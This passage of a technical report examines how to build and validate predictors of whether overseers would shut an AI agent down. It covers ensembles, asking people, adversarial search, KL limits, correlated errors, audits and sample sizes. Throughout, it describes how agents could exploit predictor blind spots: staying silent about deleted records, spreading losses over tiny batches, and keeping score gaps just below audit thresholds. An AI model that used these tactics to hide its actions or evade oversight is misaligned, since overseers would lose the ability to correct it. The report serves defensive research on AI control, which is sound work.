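Developers have an advantage here because they observe whether overseers shut the agent down after the action it took, although they never observe what overseers would have done without interference. If the agent puts the chance of shutdown at 0.40 in each of 250 episodes, there should be about 100 shutdowns. If the true chance is 0.08, there will be only about 20, which is an obvious discrepancy. The comparison is less reliable when the agent departs from the reference behaviour later in the episode, because $q$ is based on the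 assumption that it does not. It also needs many more episodes where shutdowns are rare. Distinguishing a chance of 0.02 from one of 0.01 takes a couple of thousand episodes.

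## Can the predictor's errors be found or made harmless before deployment?

A frozen predictor will have blind spots, and an agent trained against it tends to find them. Before deployment, developers can combine several predictors, ask a person when a forecast is uncertain, deliberately search for errors, or keep the agent close to behaviour like that in the predictor's training data. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from work on reward models, robots and games.

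### Several predictors instead of one

Suppose three predictors each miss a particular kind of stop with probability 0.10. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in only 1 in 1,000 cases. An ensemble of these predictors can take advantage of this with a pessimistic rule, which acts on the highest stop probability that any member predicts.

*Look Before You Leap* used an ensemble of four networks as the Blocker in simulated robot tasks. The networks learned from the same human labels, but with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Before each move, the system simulated the next few steps and blocked the move if the predicted chance of a catastrophe was too high. It averaged the four predictions, which is less cautious than using the highest one. If one network gives 0.90 and the others give 0.10, the average is 0.30. The method had fewer catastrophes than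 an ordinary Blocker with the same four networks, so the gain came from other features, such as looking ahead.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested pessimism with five reward models that differed only in their random seed. A larger model supplied the true scores, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. One pessimistic rule used the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a multiple of their variance from the average. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, neither rule led to overoptimization, whereas the plain average did when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

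Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average runs over the members' scores $r$, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score, and values in between give roughly the average minus a multiple of the variance. But if every member gives the same wrong score, the formula returns that score whatever $\beta$ is.

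Shared errors of this kind are common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, fine-tuning five times from each of five separate pretraining runs (general training on text, before training on preferences). All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about answers from a policy optimized against one of them. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles drawn from different runs usually worked better than ensembles from a single run.

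Even those ensembles had errors that every member shared. When a policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake when extrapolating far from their data. Using the lowest score in the ensemble also did worse overall than the other rules the researchers tried.

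### What agreement among predictors is worth

If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four learned judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each maths problem. The ensemble chose slightly better answers than single judges did and overrated its choices less, but no way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. (The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to see.)

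The judges' scores alone provably cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores an answer 0.8, the scores are the same whether its true quality is 0.8 or 0.3. To detect such an error, developers need outside evidence, which for a shutdown predictor means real decisions by overseers.

A shutdown baseline is more like a forecast of events than a quality score, and models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting than in scoring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large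 Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

Models still disagree in some useful ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A pessimistic rule predicts a stop whenever any member of the ensemble does, so it can catch stops that a majority vote would miss, but it also includes every member's false alarms.

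How much those false alarms matter depends on where developers apply the pessimism. Return to the agent that has deleted 200 records, and suppose three predictors give these chances of shutdown:

| Predictor | After a full report | After silence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Predictor C has a blind spot and would let silence pass. If developers compare the highest baseline (0.40) with the lowest estimate for each action, even a full report fails, because C's estimate for it is only 0.09. It seems better to calculate the drop within each predictor and judge the action by the largest drop. A full report then passes because it causes no drop in any predictor, while silence fails because of the drop in A. This avoids the worst false alarms, but silence would still pass if A and B had C's blind spot.

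### Pausing to ask a person

A system can also abstain by pausing the agent and asking a person whenever the forecast is too uncertain. Conformal prediction gives developers a rule for deciding how uncertain is too uncertain, with a guarantee that holds even if the predictor is poor.

Suppose developers stage 99 episodes with full reports and record what the overseers decide. For each episode they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the actual decision. They sort the scores and take number

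$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. With 99 episodes and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.70. In a new episode, the system then keeps every decision to which the predictor gives a probability of at least 0.30. A forecast of 0.40 for a stop keeps both "stop" and "continue", so the system asks a person. A forecast of 0.09 keeps only "continue", so the agent carries on. The actual decision will be among those kept at least 90% of the time.

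That 90% is an average over all episodes, so if overseers stop the agent in only 5% of them, the method could miss every stop and still meet its target. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on stopped episodes, but they then need at least 99 stopped episodes to limit missed stops to 1%.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new episode must be like a random draw from the same pool as the calibration episodes. An agent that changes its behaviour breaks this condition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car do not apply once the car speeds up. The car's plan depends on the safety margin, the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the plan, and the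 right margin depends on the pedestrian's behaviour.

Even if people reacted exactly as before, optimization would select the cases where the margin is too small, as it did with the chemical plants that Thind and colleagues studied. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the general problem, in which a model's training data influence which inputs it is later given. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues state that using these prediction sets to select a policy nullifies the sets' guarantee.

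Some methods partly fix this problem. If developers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect new data after every policy change and widen the margin to allow for the next one. Their method requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the agent. Such a limit is plausible for a pedestrian's movements, but nobody has one for how an overseer reacts to a differently worded report.

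### How many questions can people answer?

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000 tasks a day and the system consults the predictor 50 times per task, producing 50,000 forecasts a day. A person needs five minutes to read a full report and decide.

| Forecasts that lead to a question | Questions a day | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 8.3 |
| 0.02% | 10 | 0.8 |

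At 2%, the average task stops once for a question, and the company needs about ten full-time overseers. At 0.2%, one person could just about manage. But someone answering 100 questions a day would probably become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did, and may add little protection by the afternoon. Questions can take much less time to answer if the judgement is simple. In *Look Before You Leap*, each label took about 0.1 seconds, because people only had to see whether a robot had touched an obstacle.

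Asking overseers only when the predictor is uncertain saves labour, but it catches errors only if the predictor is uncertain where it is wrong. Training the agent makes this less likely, because the agent gains from a shutdown the predictor misses only when the predictor is confident enough that overseers aren't asked. Over time, the errors the agent still exploits would tend to be the confident ones.

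Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is may catch some of these errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trained a second network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then lowered the scores of answers whose features it reproduced badly. This reduced reward hacking in best-of-n sampling on maths problems. A shutdown predictor could use the same signal to trigger a question to overseers. But the signal would detect novelty rather than error, so an agent that got losses past the predictor by working in small, ordinary-looking batches might never trigger it.

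### Searching for rare failures

Random testing finds rare errors slowly. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 episodes, developers need at least 10,000 episodes, and more to be confident. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that learned to stand. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test as long as its training could still have missed the problem.

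The researchers sped up the search by using earlier, weaker versions of the humanoid agent, which fell far more often and in related ways. They trained a network on those falls to predict which starting positions were dangerous. They then generated many positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car. The table shows median results over five agents.

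| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The same network can help estimate how common failures are. The tester runs dangerous positions more often than they would normally occur, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, instead of 510,000.

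Developers could search for a shutdown predictor's missed stops, which are situations where overseers would shut the agent down but the predictor doesn't predict it. They could save early versions of the predictor, which miss more stops than the final one, and train a second model to recognise the situations in which those versions fail. That model would rank thousands of candidate situations, and developers would stage the highest-ranked ones with real overseers. If one in 10,000 random situations contains a serious missed stop, random testing needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding one, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If the search raises the rate to one in 50 among the staged situations, about 150 episodes are enough, or 12.5 hours.

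Confirming a missed stop takes more than that, because a single overseer's decision, unlike a simulated fall, does not show that the predictor was wrong. If the predictor gives a stop a probability of 0.09 and one overseer stops the agent, that may be chance. Out of 20 overseers, about eight would stop the agent if the true probability were 0.40, compared with about two if it were 0.09.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. This is a serious limit, because early predictors may make crude mistakes while a trained agent exploits subtle ones. Developers could therefore also use an isolated environment to train a test agent whose only goal is to get past the predictor, and study where it succeeds.

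### Repaired models that fail again

Researchers have tried this kind of adversarial training most thoroughly in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Training the opponents took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well, and they lost to human amateurs.

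In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weakness. They alternated between training an opponent against a frozen copy of the program and training the program to beat that opponent. After nine rounds, the program won the large majority of its games against every opponent it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new opponent with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, and it won 81% of its games against the program. It exploited a variant of the original weakness that human players find easy to handle.

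The repairs had some effect. When the program searched eight times as many positions before each move, the new opponent's win rate fell to 4%. But the last opponent from the nine rounds won 42% of games even when the program searched far more deeply than that. A program with a different type of neural network also lost most of its games to an adapted opponent, so the original architecture was not the cause.

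Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed opponent was easy, and that most of the effort went into finding new opponents. Similarly, 20 minutes of relabelling fixed most of the Road Runner Blocker's errors, but not all. Passing the tests that led to a repair is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has no other errors, so developers need to search for new ones after every repair.

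The Go program faced a harsher test than a shutdown predictor would, because its opponents existed only to beat it, whereas an ordinary agent exploits a predictor only when this helps with its task. But the Go researchers could use millions of examples, because a game of Go has an undisputed winner and takes few resources to play. Developers who need overseers to judge each episode could not repeat the cycle nearly as often.

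### Keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour

Developers can also try to keep the agent in familiar situations by limiting its KL divergence from a trusted policy, but by the earlier calculation, no practical limit guarantees the accuracy that a baseline needs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when the trusted policy is itself a learned imitation of people.

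Training an imitator ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to things people do, but not that it gives a tiny probability to things people would never do. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator and still behave very differently from the people being imitated.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every explanation of its data that a computer program could express, and gives simpler ones more weight. For any explanation of how the people behave, there is a second that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts that they do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well because the event has not occurred. If the second explanation's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-20}$ (about one millionth) of the first's weight. After the event, an agent can follow the reward-seeking policy indefinitely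 for a total penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats).

This bound does not depend on how well the people behaved or how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

Another experiment tested for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The experiment fixed the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Later silences added very little, because Mixtral gave a high probability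 to the pattern continuing.

Another language model preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Silence was as common or more common in longer conversations with the same budget. An agent under a shutdown constraint could likewise use part of its budget once to establish a habit of very short reports, then use little more to continue it. The experiment supports the part of the theory about simple patterns, but the agent was far too weak to show the theorem's worst case.

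Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps every plausible explanation and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, each action gets 0.4. The imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real people. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that the true explanation is kept with high probability if it was included at the start and the threshold for keeping explanations is low enough. Requests for help also become rare in the long run.

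Nobody can compute this imitator exactly. An ensemble could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation. The evidence on shared errors suggests that this would be hard to argue.

Prinster and colleagues offer a method that developers can use now. It starts with data from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any action. It then gradually loosens this limit while the estimated rate of violations stays acceptable. Its guarantee holds for finite amounts of data, and it worked in tests on biological sequence design. The method assumes that the environment does not change, so overseers would have to react to each report as they did before. The limit also becomes much more restrictive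 over long tasks, because an agent that is 5% more likely to take each of 100 steps is about 130 times more likely to take the whole sequence.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from new experience.

### Ranking the remedies

The remedies differ in what success would establish, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

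| Remedy | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic ensemble | Fewer missed stops | Members with different blind spots |
| Asking a person | Detection of some errors during use | Uncertain forecasts where the predictor is wrong, and attentive people |
| Deliberate search | Specific errors, found before deployment | A search that resembles what the agent will do |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | A limit on harm | Distance from the real policy, not an imitation, and overseers who react as before |

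A limit on harm would be the most useful remedy, but its conditions are the hardest to meet for a capable agent on long tasks. Deliberate search is probably the best use of a limited budget, because it produces failures that other people can check. It can also test the other remedies if developers run it against the whole system, with the ensemble, the rule for asking questions and the limit on divergence all in place. Given the results in Go, a search that finds nothing shows only that an adversary with a certain amount of training found no gap. That is reassuring only if the adversary trained for longer, and with more freedom, than the agent will.

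## Who should train and validate the predictor?

A team under pressure to release an agent has a reason to end the search for missed stops early, so it matters who runs that search. Someone also has to collect the overseers' decisions, train the predictor, keep it away from the agent, and decide when it is accurate enough to freeze. Four groups could do this work: the team that trains the agent, a separate team at the same company, the deployer (the organisation that uses the agent and employs its overseers), and an outside evaluator or regulator.

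Nobody appears to have compared these groups in an experiment. The ratings below are judgements about what each group can see and what it stands to gain.

| Candidate | Access to data on the agent | Knowledge of the overseers | Motive for a low baseline | Ability to keep the predictor secret from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that trains the agent | Full | Poor | Strong | Poor |
| Separate team, same company | Full, if managers allow it | Poor | Moderate | Fair |
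| Deployer | Its own logs | Best | Mixed | Poor once the agent is at work |
| Outside evaluator or regulator | Whatever a contract or law grants | Poor | Weak | Good |

The team that trains the agent gets credit for finished tasks, and a low baseline lets the agent finish more of them. This incentive can bias even an honest team. Since false alarms draw more complaints than missed stops, the team's corrections will tend to lower the estimates. The team's code and documents are also the most likely to end up in the agent's training data.

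A separate team can keep the predictor on servers that the agent's training team cannot read, but both teams usually answer to managers with the same release date. The deployer knows its overseers and can stage episodes with them. It also wants the work finished, but it bears the loss when 200 customer records disappear. It is hard for the deployer to keep the predictor secret because the agent works inside the deployer's systems and may have permission to open the folder that holds the predictor's documentation.

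An outside evaluator gains nothing when the agent finishes a job, but its predictor may forecast too few shutdowns if it wants its contract renewed. A regulator could err toward forecasting too many, since a predictor that always forecasts a shutdown never misses one, and the regulator takes the blame for accidents but doesn't bear the losses from false alarms.

It seems best for the deployer to supply the overseers and their decisions, a separate team at the developer to train the predictor, and an outsider to test it on cases that neither has seen. Keeping those cases secret probably matters more than keeping the predictor secret. The Road Runner agent found a gap in the Blocker without any information about it, whereas a team that has seen the test cases can fix the predictor's errors on those cases and leave the others.

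### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Dividing the work makes the groups independent as organisations, but their predictors may still have learned from the same episodes or overseers, or descend from the same pretrained model. For example, two companies' predictors are not independent if both companies fine-tune the same open-weight model on labels from the same contractor.

Engineers have long known that separate teams make the same mistakes. Some critical systems run several programs written by different teams and take a majority vote, on the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.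 Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed together. Students at different universities had made the same errors. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero at one of the points, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means the points are on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also warn that they studied only one application, and that their result does not make voting useless.

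*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, across five agent systems and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

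Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419, so voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the shared ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that, on 224 problems, groups of five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have brought, and less than 30% when all five came from one model.

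A second predictor from a second team is therefore worth having, but multiplying the two miss rates would understate how often both predictors miss, because they share some mistakes. These shared mistakes are likely to occur where the task is unclear. For example, if the written definition of a full report does not mention backups, both teams may follow it and underrate the deletion of a backup.

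### Models that err together

Using a model from a different company or model family reduces shared errors only modestly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture about 8, so most of the agreement was present even between models that shared neither. Models from different companies may also have a common origin that isn't public. On another leaderboard, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

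*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found similar correlations in forecasting, suggests three causes: models learn from much the same internet text, developers fine-tune them in similar ways, and they have similar architectures. The models also tend to err in the same direction. For a shutdown baseline, that would mean several predictors underestimating the chance of the same shutdown.

A validator can measure the overlap before relying on a second model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score of the form

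$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Suppose two predictors each give the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases. If they erred independently, both would be right or both wrong in 82% of cases ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). If this actually happens in 91%, then $\kappa = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$, and half of the possible extra overlap is present. The researchers' full version also takes account of the probabilities that the models give.

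They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A validator that uses a language model to stand in for overseers may therefore pass a predictor because the predictor and the language model make the same mistakes.

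### Does a relative make an easier target?

A predictor that favours related models is a problem, but one that related models can exploit more easily would be worse. Wang and colleagues separated these problems in their study of rent-seeking, an economics term for gaining income without creating value. They trained small policies and frozen reward models from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Two larger reward models supplied the true score.

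All the frozen models were trained on one pool of comparisons, to which each family contributed equally. Qwen models learned faster, so the researchers trained them on 3,000 comparisons and the others on 20,000, which brought each family to about 79% accuracy. Any remaining advantage for same-family pairs should then come from shared ancestry. The researchers also fixed their hypotheses and measures before running each experiment.

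They called the unsupported share of a policy's gain the capture index:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in true score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

If the proxy score rises by 1.00 standard deviation and the true score by 0.58, the index is 0.42. An index above 1 means the true score has fallen.

Reward models overrated their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations compared with models from other families. This bias existed before any optimization, and selecting the best of up to 256 answers hardly changed it. The bias did not clearly make exploitation easier. With matched accuracy, the capture index was 0.6 percentage points higher for same-family pairs under best-of-n sampling. Under reinforcement learning, which covered only Qwen and Llama, the difference was 0.2 points at an equal distance from the starting policy, but the confidence interval ran from −10 to 10,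 so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The amount of training data mattered far more. With the best of 64 answers, the capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. A developer with a limited budget should probably pay for more overseer decisions before paying extra for an unrelated base model.

This advice needs qualifying when the predictor is used as a baseline. A constant bias in the agent's favour does little harm in a reward, but in a baseline a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would lower a 0.30 chance of shutdown to roughly 0.27, a change three times the tolerance of 0.01. This calculation treats a stop as a normally distributed score crossing a threshold. The shift mostly cancels if the same predictor supplies both sides of the constraint, so shared ancestry is more worrying when two different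 models supply them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about independent training data, since all the reward models used the same pool. Wang and colleagues cite Lucas Pinto's finding that monitors are best at catching attacks from the model family used to calibrate the monitors. They reconcile the two results by suggesting that expertise comes from experience with a family, not from shared origin. By that reasoning, a predictor should be trained on many episodes involving the agent's model family, whatever model the predictor itself is built from.

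### Equal accuracy, different blind spots

The Qwen and Llama reward models used for reinforcement learning had the same accuracy, 79.8%, but produced policies with opposite habits. Neither reward model could check facts. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about nonexistent laws, novels and companies. Policies trained against the Qwen model, which favored confident detail, invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama model, which favored a show of diligence, did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

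Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion also received far more reward than it deserved, but it did not become more common, because neither reward model scored it above a correct answer. A policy therefore seems to exploit a blind spot when the error makes bad behaviour score higher than good behaviour, as most missed stops do.

The researchers looked for other habits by removing one feature from an answer and scoring it again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with a Llama reward model. Greater length was associated with 14% to 30% of the gain, depending on the pair of policy and reward model. Formatting also became more common during preference training in three published series of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A validator could test the predictor in a similar way by changing one detail that should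 not matter in a staged history, such as a report's layout or the number of batches, and checking whether the estimate changes.

### Frequent checks and rare fines

Wang and colleagues also tested audits, in which the training process sometimes replaced the proxy score with the true score and subtracted a fine if the answer was badly overrated. In three conditions, the chance of an audit times the size of the fine was the same, so a simple economic model predicts that all three would deter equally well. Judges from another model family then compared the final answers with those of the starting policy.

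| Audits during training | Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Wins against starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| True score for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

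Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The researchers say this is partly because a rare, huge fine lets a few answers dominate an update and makes training erratic. Auditing 5% of answers without any fine raised the win rate only to 68.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the fines.

Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it well above the Llama one. This approach had the highest win rate of any partial auditing scheme, but it used more audits than planned because the two models disagreed more as the policy changed. Per audit, random checks did about as well. A policy could also avoid targeted audits by keeping the gap between the two scores below the threshold. The number of answers just below the threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. This is only a weak sign of evasion,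 since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

Two popular remedies did worse than no audit. Penalizing length reduced the win rate to 60.4%, and rewarding the lower of two scores from different model families reduced it to 61.4%. The second result is evidence against assuming that the lower score from two unrelated models is safe to optimize against.

The policies had at most 2 billion parameters, and the audits covered only a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model. An audit also supplied the true score immediately, whereas checking an agent's report requires an overseer's time and a reliable record of what happened.

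### How many cases does validation take?

Suppose a validator tests the predictor on $n$ independent cases in which overseers would have stopped the agent, and the predictor misses none. If the true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

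The validator therefore needs to test the predictor on 30,000 stops to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Episodes without a stop do not count, so if 3% of decisions are stops, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, the validator needs a million decisions.

| Miss rate to rule out | Stops needed, with no misses | Decisions needed if 3% are stops | Decisions needed if 0.1% are stops |
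|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 30 million |

At five minutes each, a million decisions would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people. Staging episodes so that half of them lead to a stop reduces this to 5,000 hours, but the result then applies only to the staged mixture of stops. If the predictor misses a single stop, the number of stops needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. After the predictor is repaired, the validator needs new cases.

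The cases must also be independent. If the validator writes 300 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each, the predictor may get all the variations of a scenario right or wrong together. The 30,000 cases then provide little more evidence than 300 would, which is only enough to rule out miss rates of 1 in 100 or higher.

Combining predictors does not make it easier to show that misses are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, even when several programs back each other up. Testers would have to assume that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment could justify that assumption at such low rates. A shutdown predictor may not need to be as reliable as flight software,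 but developers would face the same difficulty if they claimed that the predictors in an ensemble almost never all miss the same case.

### When the agent chooses the cases

Even a clean result on 30,000 stops describes only the mixture of cases in the test. Training changes that mixture. Suppose no kind of stop is more than $r$ times as common under the trained agent as it was in the test. The bound then becomes

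$$\text{miss rate under the agent} \;\le\; \frac{3r}{n}$$

With $n = 30{,}000$ and $r = 1{,}000$, it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. A factor of 1,000 is plausible for a habit that training reinforces. If one stop in 100,000 in the test mixture involves losses spread over tiny batches, the test has a 74% chance of containing none. An agent that learns to spread losses this way could make such stops the usual kind. Nobody can calculate $r$ in advance for behaviour that the agent has not yet learned, so a larger test before training cannot solve the problem.

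Random checks during deployment can test the predictor on what the agent actually does. For a randomly chosen share of jobs, staff compile a full report from records that the agent cannot edit. A real overseer reads the report and decides whether to stop the agent, without seeing the predictor's estimate. The validator then compares the overseers' decisions with the estimates. The agent still chooses how it behaves but has no control over which jobs are checked.

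Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a day and checks 5% of them. At five minutes each, the 50 checks take about four hours. If 3% of the checked jobs lead to a stop, a month of 20 working days yields 30 stops. If the predictor misses none of them, the company can bound its miss rate at 10%. A year without misses would yield about 375 stops and a bound of 0.8%, if the agent and its overseers stay much the same. That bound is much looser than 1 in 10,000, but it applies to the agent in use.

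Random checks are more likely to catch a trick that the agent repeats. If the agent hides losses in 60 jobs, a 5% check has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the overseer can notice the loss if the records show it. A trick that the agent uses only once escapes the check 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore a poor defence against a single catastrophic act, and preventing one requires limits on what the agent can do.

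Training the agent on the results of these checks may deter concealment, as in the audit experiment, but it also teaches the agent which behaviour the checks overlook. Developers have to decide whether to do it. Once Wang and colleagues had used their true score in training, they stopped treating it as a neutral measure and relied on separate judges for the outcome. A validator could similarly reserve some checks for measurement and keep their results out of the agent's training. Extra checks on suspicious jobs are also useful, but they should not enter the estimate of the miss rate, because those jobs are not typical.

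### What current rules ask for

Most rules about stopping AI concern the shutdown mechanism. The EU AI Act will require that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that an agent's kill switch run on a separate layer, where the agent cannot tamper with it. Chinese guidance calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. A validator can check these mechanisms by triggering them. None of these rules requires a forecast of whether overseers would have stopped the agent if it had reported honestly.

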